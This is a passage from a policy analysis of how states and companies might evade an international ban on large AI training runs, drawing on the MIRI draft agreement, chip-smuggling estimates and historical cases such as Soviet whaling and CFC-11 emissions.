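The most detailed proposal for an international ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, after the developer had shown them its code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission.

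A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, because progress in either would let developers do more with the same hardware.

Members would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A group small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be too slow to break the ban in a reasonable time.

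Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of its chips and would then update it at least every 90 days. It would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and even broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction.

If a member suspected another of cheating, it could demand an explanation within five days and request a short-notice inspection. The coalition could respond to a violation with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips or economic sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage the violator's project with a cyberattack or destroy its hardware with military force. States outside the agreement would face the same threat.

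The draft therefore combines a prohibition with reporting duties and a form of licensing. A state would gain little from a false hardware declaration in itself, but the declaration would leave it with chips it could use to break the training ban.

### Hiding chips before the first count

The best time to hide chips would be before the first declaration, when inspectors have no register to compare with what they find. Owners have to account for a registered chip at every update and transfer, but inspectors have to discover that an unregistered chip exists.

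A government wouldn't have to hide many chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calculates that 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, enough to break the ban, in about 12 days, assuming low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed. A state with a million of these chips could declare 99.9% of them and still have enough left to do this. Outside researchers think they can reliably find only clusters of at least 10,000 chips.

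Some honest declarations would be incomplete too. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors found an undeclared cluster there, the government could plausibly blame a private smuggler, and other states might struggle to disprove it.

Even a government that intended to obey might leave some chips undeclared as insurance, in case the agreement collapsed or a rival turned out to have cheated. Declared chips would be poor insurance, because a state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and either surrender or disable its large clusters. If every government reasoned this way, each would be right to suspect the others.

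Scher and colleagues would have inspectors start with the largest clusters, monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth. The search for the smallest would take two years. Working in stages suits the inspectors' limited capacity, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that it might also give states more opportunities to hide chips. Their main answer is to have intelligence agencies start counting other countries' chips before the agreement begins.

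### How a rival's choice affects the gain

A company evading a domestic ban usually has several competitors, and the authorities care little about which of them wins. When two states are rivals, the value of a forbidden model to one state depends heavily on whether the other has one.

The table gives one state's payoffs on an arbitrary scale, and its rival has the same payoffs. If neither state trains a forbidden model, each gets 60. If both have one, each gets 40, because they are in a dangerous race. If only one state has one, it gets 100 and its rival gets 10. Training in secret lowers a state's payoff by 10, and filing reports lowers it by 2. The table leaves out discovery and retaliation.

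| Rule and choice | Rival follows the rule | Rival breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ban: obey | 60 | 10 |
| Ban: cheat | 90 | 30 |
| **Gain from cheating** | **30** | **20** |
| Reporting: report | 38 | 38 |
| Reporting: hide the run | 30 | 30 |
| **Gain from hiding** | **−8** | **−8** |

Under the ban, a state gains 30 by cheating if its rival obeys and 20 if its rival also cheats. The more confident a state is that its rival will obey, the more it can expect to gain from cheating. Both states would do better if both obeyed than if both cheated, but without enforcement each has a reason to cheat whatever the other does.

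Under mutual reporting, both states train their models whether or not they file reports, so a state's gain from hiding a run is the same whether its rival reports or hides. With these figures, that gain is negative because secrecy costs more than filing.

The figures for the ban reflect two motives for cheating. A state that trusts its rival may cheat to get ahead, and a state that distrusts its rival may cheat to avoid falling behind. Verification can weaken both motives. Suppose that each state has the same chance of catching the other cheating, that a state caught cheating gets 0, and that its rival is then as well off as if the cheating had never happened.

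If the chance of discovery is below a third, a state gains by cheating even when it is sure that its rival is obeying. At a 40% chance, cheating on an obedient rival brings an average of 54, compared with 60 for obeying. But if the state were sure that its rival was cheating, it would get about 32 by cheating too and 30 by obeying. It would therefore cheat if it thought there was more than about a 71% chance that its rival was cheating. Once the chance of discovery passes about 43%, the state does better by obeying, whatever it believes about its rival.

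Verification makes cheating likely to fail, which deters states that would cheat to get ahead. It also reassures states that would cheat out of fear that a rival will, since they have less to lose by complying if the rival is likely to fail. Without good detection, a threat of retaliation does little for these fearful states, because they can't retaliate against a project they never discover.

The draft agreement's inspection powers are weaker than its short deadlines suggest. Short-notice inspections would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's own intelligence agencies and on informants, whom members would protect from retaliation and offer asylum. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but a state can have good reasons to refuse even when it has nothing forbidden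 to hide.

### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though an arms race leaves both sides poorer. Their explanation is that inspectors thorough enough to prove that a state is obeying may also learn how to defeat it. Fear of cheating alone can't explain the lack of agreements, they argue, because a state could ease that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

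In their model, one state may arm secretly while another monitors it. Simplified to leave out the effect of delay, the condition for the first state to keep its promise is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × R ≥ λG − a

where λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a programme that has not yet succeeded. R is what the state loses if the deal collapses, G is what it gains from the new weapons, and a is the cost of the programme. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

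Suppose R is 20, G is 100 and a is 2. Monitoring must then catch at least a third of unfinished programmes if a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, and 87.5% if the chance is 20%. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, which is discouraging for a ban on training runs that could take less than two weeks.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to one side and is safe enough for the other. If catching more than 60% of programmes would require inspections so intrusive that the monitoring state could gain by attacking, the two states could make a deal in the slower case but not in the faster one. They show in their online appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

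Their starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspections could have proved Iraq's compliance, but they might also have helped someone kill Saddam. The obstruction, which American officials took as a sign of guilt, contributed to the invasion of 2003.

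For some weapons, states have found ways to check compliance without exposing too many military secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Limiting these would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have exposed how low its military supplies were. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting almost any Soviet missile site, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two countries later agreed to use a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

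An AI agreement would raise the same difficulty. A rival could use a register of chips to find targets if it wanted to cripple the country's AI industry. The draft lists this as an advantage, because governments could disable a violator's chips more easily if the chips were concentrated in known places. Inspectors who examined training code and data might also learn about military projects or commercial methods.

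A state's compliance cost, c, can therefore be far larger than the cost of paperwork. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and reporting it would expose secrets worth $3 billion to the government. With no expected penalty, the break-even multiplier under a reporting law would be 4. The state might rationally hide a lawful run at a multiplier of 3, which would make no sense for a company whose report cost only a few million dollars.

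Some parts of the draft would reduce this problem. Governments would try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which would make monitoring easier and expose fewer unrelated secrets to inspectors. Sensitive military sites could use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. The electrical probes described earlier might do for AI chips what the sensor did for missiles, if they worked on large clusters and both sides trusted them.

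A further difficulty is that states want to control military uses of a technology without giving up its civilian benefits (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). Large warships had no civilian equivalent, but the same data centre could serve a chatbot in the morning and train a military model in the afternoon.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The clearest case of a state secretly breaking a ban is the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention took effect in 1975 and prohibited states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It did not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

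The Soviet Union joined the treaty and expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that officially produced vaccines and other civilian products. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts disagreed about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

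Almost every term in the calculation favoured cheating. The chance of discovery was low, the formal penalty was weak, and the military could use the weapons even if there were no customers for them. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969, so the Soviet Union could expect a successful programme to give it an advantage. The Soviet state could also hide the work inside a real civilian industry, as a government might with AI.

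Fear may have mattered too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but the treaty gave Soviet officials no reliable way to check. We can't tell from Alibek's account how much this suspicion influenced Soviet leaders, who might have wanted the weapons anyway.

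The programme also casts doubt on the idea that secrets known to many people rarely last. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, and it ran for well over a decade before Pasechnik defected. If each of them had independently had the small chance of talking assumed earlier for a company's staff, someone would almost certainly have reported it in that time. A state can hide the full project from most workers, persuade them that the work is patriotic, and imprison those who talk.

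Adding inspections later proved difficult. In 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits, but the visits lapsed and Russia never let the other two countries into its main military biological laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty, arguing that it would endanger national security and companies' confidential information. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict both refusals.

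This is only one case, and it probably overstates how easily a state could hide AI training. A biological weapons laboratory can be small and needs no parts that only a few companies can make. The Soviet programme is stronger evidence against an unverified ban than against an agreement with inspectors and a register of chips.

### Could other states enforce an AI agreement?

Supporters of an agreement think that inspectors could make violations very hard to hide. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for combining digital records with inspectors who work alongside a laboratory's staff, question them and examine the hardware. This would be a powerful check on declared sites, but it wouldn't cover sites the inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart also think many AI agreements could be verified with strong political will, but they warn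 that most of the methods need years of development.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that leaders could come to see superintelligence as a threat to everyone, including whoever builds it. A leader who believed this would value sole possession of the forbidden model at much less than the table's 100. If that value fell below 70, cheating on a rival that obeys would bring less than obeying, even with no chance of discovery.

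But leaders would have to believe that the model they were tempted to train was dangerous. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and companies already sell some models trained with more compute than that. It deliberately sets the limit low because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so it also bans many useful models. A government could accept that superintelligence would be disastrous and still expect a somewhat better military model to be safe.

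Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order and the United States wants to preserve it. Trachtenberg is writing about arms control in general, and the agreements of the Cold War show that hostile states can sometimes limit particular weapons. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more modestly that technical verification is of little use until both sides are open to a deal. Each side has to weigh the shared benefits of cooperation against its hope of getting its own best outcome.

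Retaliation is much more credible against some states than others. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on its nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for stopping a forbidden programme by force. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a nuclear war.

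If one of those two countries is caught cheating, the most likely punishment is that the other resumes training. The violator would then get 40 from an open race, minus the 10 it had already spent on secrecy. With the payoffs in the table, the chance of discovery needed to deter a country from cheating while its rival complies would rise from a third to a half.

A higher cap might make enforcement easier. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state capable of building nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero weapons than under a limit of 100, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the rival has none. Similarly, a secret model would give a state less of an advantage if its rival could lawfully train one nearly as good. But a higher cap would also permit the more powerful models that the MIRI researchers consider too dangerous to build.

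The problem of verifying a low cap also changes over time. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. *Sovereign by necessity?* observes that a determined state can always build last year's model, which may already exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly for this reason, but research is harder to monitor than chips. They estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and suggest interviewing them and tracking where they work. A rival government might regard this as an attempt to recruit spies.

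The MIRI researchers accept that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement they propose. They sketch a gradual path in which the United States and China would first exchange limited information about their chips, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate a ban. The early disclosures would help each side estimate how many chips the other ought to declare. They would also give a government that expected a ban early warning to start setting chips aside.

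## What have other reporting duties and bans shown about evasion?

No country has yet banned large training runs, so the evidence on evasion comes from other rules. People have evaded many of these, and some cases are well documented. The closest case is the smuggling of AI chips into China, which breaks a US rule on selling training hardware rather than on training itself.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

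The United States began controlling exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later. The controls are formally a licensing system, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but they worked much like a ban because officials refused applications by default. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for certain chips.

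Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, because nobody can count them directly. The supply-side estimate started with the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It adjusted that total down for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, and up for undetected smuggling. The market-side estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, then allowed for buyers who didn't use dealers.

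The supply method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the market method about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate would be enough for 66 clusters that could each perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month. But the chips are spread across many buyers, most of whom probably own far too few for a large run.

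Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists detect. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud had found similar rates. That is close to the 30% chance of discovery in the worked example, but it doesn't confirm the example, because Epoch AI didn't measure the rate.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' figures implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS warned that such data were probably unreliable. Its central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI based its market method partly on this work, so the two estimates are not independent.

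Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

### What the prosecutions show

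The largest case became public in March 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to supply China, and that at least $510 million of them went there within a few weeks in spring 2025. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged. One of its contractors pleaded guilty in October. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges.

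Other cases vary greatly in size. According to the US Department of Justice, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips. In November 2025, the department announced charges against four people in a Florida case involving 400 older A100 chips. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another arrest in October 2026.

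Conspiring to break the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That threat may have deterred many people, but enough were still willing to smuggle to supply a large market. Offenders may also expect much less than the maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reported a sentence of one year and one day. One case can't show what courts usually impose, but a 25% chance of one year in prison deters far less than a 25% chance of 20 years.

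The buyers risk even less. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is legal within China, so once the chips arrive, US authorities can punish the people who sent them but can't easily recover the chips. The buyers are in much the same position as the state that keeps its forbidden model after discovery, whose break-even multiplier was 6.5 instead of 3.5.

Investigations can also be slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to news reports cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The US government did not put Megaspeed on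 its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China. Megaspeed told reporters that it had cooperated with inspections and, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), has hired a law firm to lead a full count of its chips. But if the suspicions are correct, a buyer would have had well over a year to use the chips before the blacklisting, and a large training run takes only a few months.

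### Did buyers try lawful alternatives first?

Chinese companies had two main lawful ways to get American computing power. They could buy the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the controls and has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed. They could also rent more powerful chips in data centres outside China, which the US rules generally allowed.

Chinese buyers used both lawful workarounds and smuggling on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for it. Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after the first lawful workarounds, since a CNAS analysis in late 2023 found relatively little of it. But the two soon overlapped. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 159,000 H100-equivalents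 in 2024, when buyers could still import the H20 without a licence.

The US restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China gives a rough test of whether buyers evade rules more when their legal alternative gets worse. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while the restriction was in force. Demand for smuggled chips then appeared to fall when the US government lifted it, as the calculation predicts. But Nvidia's much more powerful B200 chip also reached smugglers around this time, so some buyers may have wanted the newer chip rather than a replacement for the H20. The period after July is hard to interpret because China later restricted H20 imports itself.

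Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power tripled to 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, but the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds. More powerful chips account for the rest of the growth. These figures don't track individual buyers, so they can't show whether a particular company tried renting before it bought from a smuggler.

Lawful and unlawful routes could also look very similar. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to supply these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even one in another country. The same company could usually rent the same chips from a foreign cloud provider without a licence. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones partly by exploiting loopholes in the controls.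 Anthropic is not neutral, because it competes with those laboratories and wants tighter controls, but many American legislators agree with it.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting compute. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. Linked data centres count as one, and data centres that already provide this much compute have 90 days to obtain a licence.

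The rule also covers ordinary chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies will also have to identify their users. The rule makes evasion easier to detect, which should reduce smuggling, but it also makes the legal alternative worse, which should increase it. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger, because the rule is only a few weeks old.

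### Danish taxpayers and the power of a second report

Smuggling figures depend on guesses about undetected crime. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) largely avoided this problem in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, an experiment with the Danish tax authorities. They drew a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and had officials thoroughly audit half of them, whether or not their returns looked suspicious, so the audits also revealed cheating by people investigators would normally have left alone.

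Tax evasion in Denmark depended on whether anyone besides the taxpayer reported the income. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authorities, and taxpayers evaded tax on only about 0.3% of this income. When only the taxpayer reported the income, as with much income from self-employment, taxpayers left out roughly 40%. Overall evasion was about 2% of income, because someone else reports nearly all Danish income.

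The researchers also tested whether taxpayers responded to the risk of discovery. Audited taxpayers declared more self-reported income the following year. The team then sent some employees letters saying that they would be audited or had a 50% chance of it, and these letters also increased reported income. Neither the audits nor the letters had much effect on income that employers and banks had already reported, because people had little room to cheat on it.

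Honesty can't explain most of the difference in evasion between wage earners and self-employed people, even if wage earners are more honest. The same taxpayers often had both kinds of income, and information from third parties predicted evasion much better than social background did. The audits missed some evasion, particularly untraceable cash payments, so the true difference was probably larger.

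A developer that calculates its own training compute is in much the same position as a self-employed Dane, whose income no employer reports to the tax authority. Chip suppliers and cloud companies could report what they sold or rented to the developer, much as an employer reports wages. But these reports are reliable only if the supplier's staff are honest, and prosecutors allege that one of Super Micro's founders helped deceive the company's own compliance team.

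### Why people split cash deposits

Danish taxpayers owe tax on the income they report, but US bank customers owe nothing when their cash transactions are reported. Under rules dating from the 1970s, a bank must tell the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The bank fills in the form, and the customer has to prove their identity. Holding or depositing that much cash is legal.

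Some customers still break a large sum into smaller deposits so that the bank has nothing to report. Congress made this a crime, known as structuring, in 1986. The offence covers anyone who splits deposits to prevent a report, even if they earned the money honestly and paid tax on it.

Drug dealers and tax evaders have an obvious motive to evade reporting, because a report could lead investigators to another crime. But in 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the US tax service, reviewed a sample of cases in which officials had seized money for suspected structuring. In about 91% of them, the money appeared to come from a lawful source. Many of the owners ran small businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations.

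The 91% figure can't be applied to everyone who splits deposits, because the sample covered seizures that rested mainly on the deposits themselves, and prosecutors usually charge drug dealers with drug offences too. The review still shows that people sometimes evade a reporting duty even when they seem to have nothing serious to hide.

One of them was Carole Hinders, who ran a restaurant in Iowa. Tax officials seized about $33,000 from her in 2013 and later returned it. She said she had kept her deposits small because her mother had told her it would save the bank paperwork. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had bought several bank cheques, each below the limit, to pay a casino debt. Prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

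The calculation for a reporting law explains this behaviour well. Splitting a deposit takes only another trip to the bank, and someone who doesn't know about the law expects no penalty, so even a slight dislike of forms or officials is enough reason to do it. Filing a false compute report takes just as little effort, though a large AI developer could hardly claim ignorance of the law.

### The return of a banned gas

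CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required countries to end almost all production by 2010. Governments report their production to the treaty's secretariat, and by 2010 they were reporting almost none.

Scientists also measure the gas in the air at remote stations. If nobody is producing it, the amount should fall steadily as old foam and refrigerators release what is left. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) reports that the fall slowed by about half after 2012. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

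*Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China* (Rigby et al., 2019) then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already contacted Chinese foam manufacturers for its report *Blowing It* (2018), and eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the permitted alternatives and made good foam, and the government was tightening limits on one of the main substitutes.

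China responded with factory inspections, seizures and prosecutions, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the rise. The timing strongly suggests that publicity and enforcement ended most of the illegal production, although nobody can separate their effects.

Each foam maker saved only a modest amount, but its chance of being caught must have seemed small. The violators could hide from inspectors and leave their production out of official reports, but the gas still reached the measuring stations. The measurements therefore revealed the total amount of evasion before anyone knew who was responsible.

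Even so, about five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. In that time, a developer could finish a training run and profit from the model for years. A training run also leaves no gas in the atmosphere to measure, and the closest equivalent is records of chip production and sales.

### How the Soviet Union hid its whales

The International Whaling Commission, founded after the Second World War, limited how many whales its members could catch and banned the hunting of some species. Each government reported its own catch and employed the inspectors on its factory ships. The Soviet Union accepted these rules but broke them for decades.

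In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014) use surviving Soviet records to estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales worldwide after the Second World War and failed to report about 180,000 of them. Misreporting was worst for protected or scarce species. In the Southern Hemisphere, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpback whales but killed more than 48,000. It also reported killing four southern right whales, which were supposed to have complete protection, but killed more than 3,000.

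The fleets hunted to meet production targets rather than great demand for whale products, and they wasted much of what they caught. Crews received bonuses for exceeding the targets, and a good season could lead officials to raise the next year's target. Crews and their managers could therefore gain a lot even when the country gained little.

Almost nothing in the system discouraged false reports. Under-reporting took no effort, no outsider could check reports against the catch, and the Commission had no power to fine a member or confiscate its ships. Biologists in Australia and New Zealand noticed around 1960 that humpback numbers had collapsed more than the reported catches could explain, but they had no proof of illegal hunting.

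From the 1950s, members discussed placing independent observers on ships, but the scheme did not begin until 1972. Soviet cheating then fell sharply but did not stop. The rest of the world learned its extent only in 1993 and 1994, when Alexey Yablokov, a Russian biologist and government adviser, made it public. Like the Soviet biological weapons programme, this violation involved many people and stayed secret for years.

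The whaling limits failed even though they were caps, which still let the Soviet Union catch some whales legally. A cap on training compute could fail in the same way if regulators still depended on developers' own figures. A company's internal auditor would be little more independent than a Soviet inspector on a Soviet ship.

### Comparing the five cases

| Rule | What compliance cost | What evasion gained | What secrecy cost | How discovery came |
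|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Weaker or rented chips | Powerful chips under the buyer's control | Brokers, false documents and higher prices | Supplier counts, investigations and trade records |
| Danish tax on self-reported income | The tax owed | The tax saved | Very little | Random audits |
| US cash reports | A form and an identity check | Privacy, or protection for another crime | More trips to the bank | Patterns in bank records |
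| Ban on CFC-11 | Dearer or scarcer substitutes | Cheaper foam | Probably little | Air measurements, then field investigations |
| Soviet whaling limits | Missed production targets | Bonuses and larger catches | Very little | Disclosures by insiders decades later |

Hiding cost little in four of these cases, so they can't show how many people would evade a rule if hiding made the work two or three times as expensive. The chip trade comes closest to that situation, since smuggled chips sometimes sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Enough buyers pay that mark-up to support a large market, but the mark-up applies only to the hardware, not to the other costs of a covert run.

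The evidence also varies in quality. Random audits catch people who would otherwise have got away with it, and air measurements include gas from factories that no inspector has visited. Most other records cover only evaders who were caught, and these may give a distorted picture of the rest, who may have been more careful or operated on a smaller scale. None of the five cases involves a training run, which produces a model that the violator can copy and keep using indefinitely, unlike a whale or a tonne of gas.

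With those limits in mind, the cases can test whether people evade disclosure mainly when it would cost them money or expose something forbidden. Underreported self-employment income in Denmark fits the first reason. False whaling reports, unreported CFC-11 and false declarations about where chips were going fit the second. In those three cases, a truthful report would have revealed that someone was breaking a ban or a cap, and the evasion of reporting followed from that.

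But a bill alone was not enough to make people evade. Danish wage earners would also have saved money by declaring less, yet they hardly ever did so when their employer had already reported their pay. Conversely, many of the small businesses that split their deposits did so even though they faced no bill and had no crime to conceal. People may therefore evade a harmless report if evasion takes almost no effort and they underestimate the penalty.

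Failure to report can also be accidental. US factories have had to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and many failed to file in the early years. *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting* (Brehm and Hamilton, 1996) studied factories in Minnesota and concluded that ignorance of the rule explained more of these failures than deliberate evasion did. A regulator that finds an unreported training run at a small company should therefore consider whether the company knew it had crossed the threshold.

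None of these cases includes a company that spent heavily to avoid a report that would not have led to a bill or revealed anything illegal. This is what the calculation for reporting laws predicts. Investigators would also find no such company if some existed and hid well, but those companies would be spending a lot to hide something harmless.
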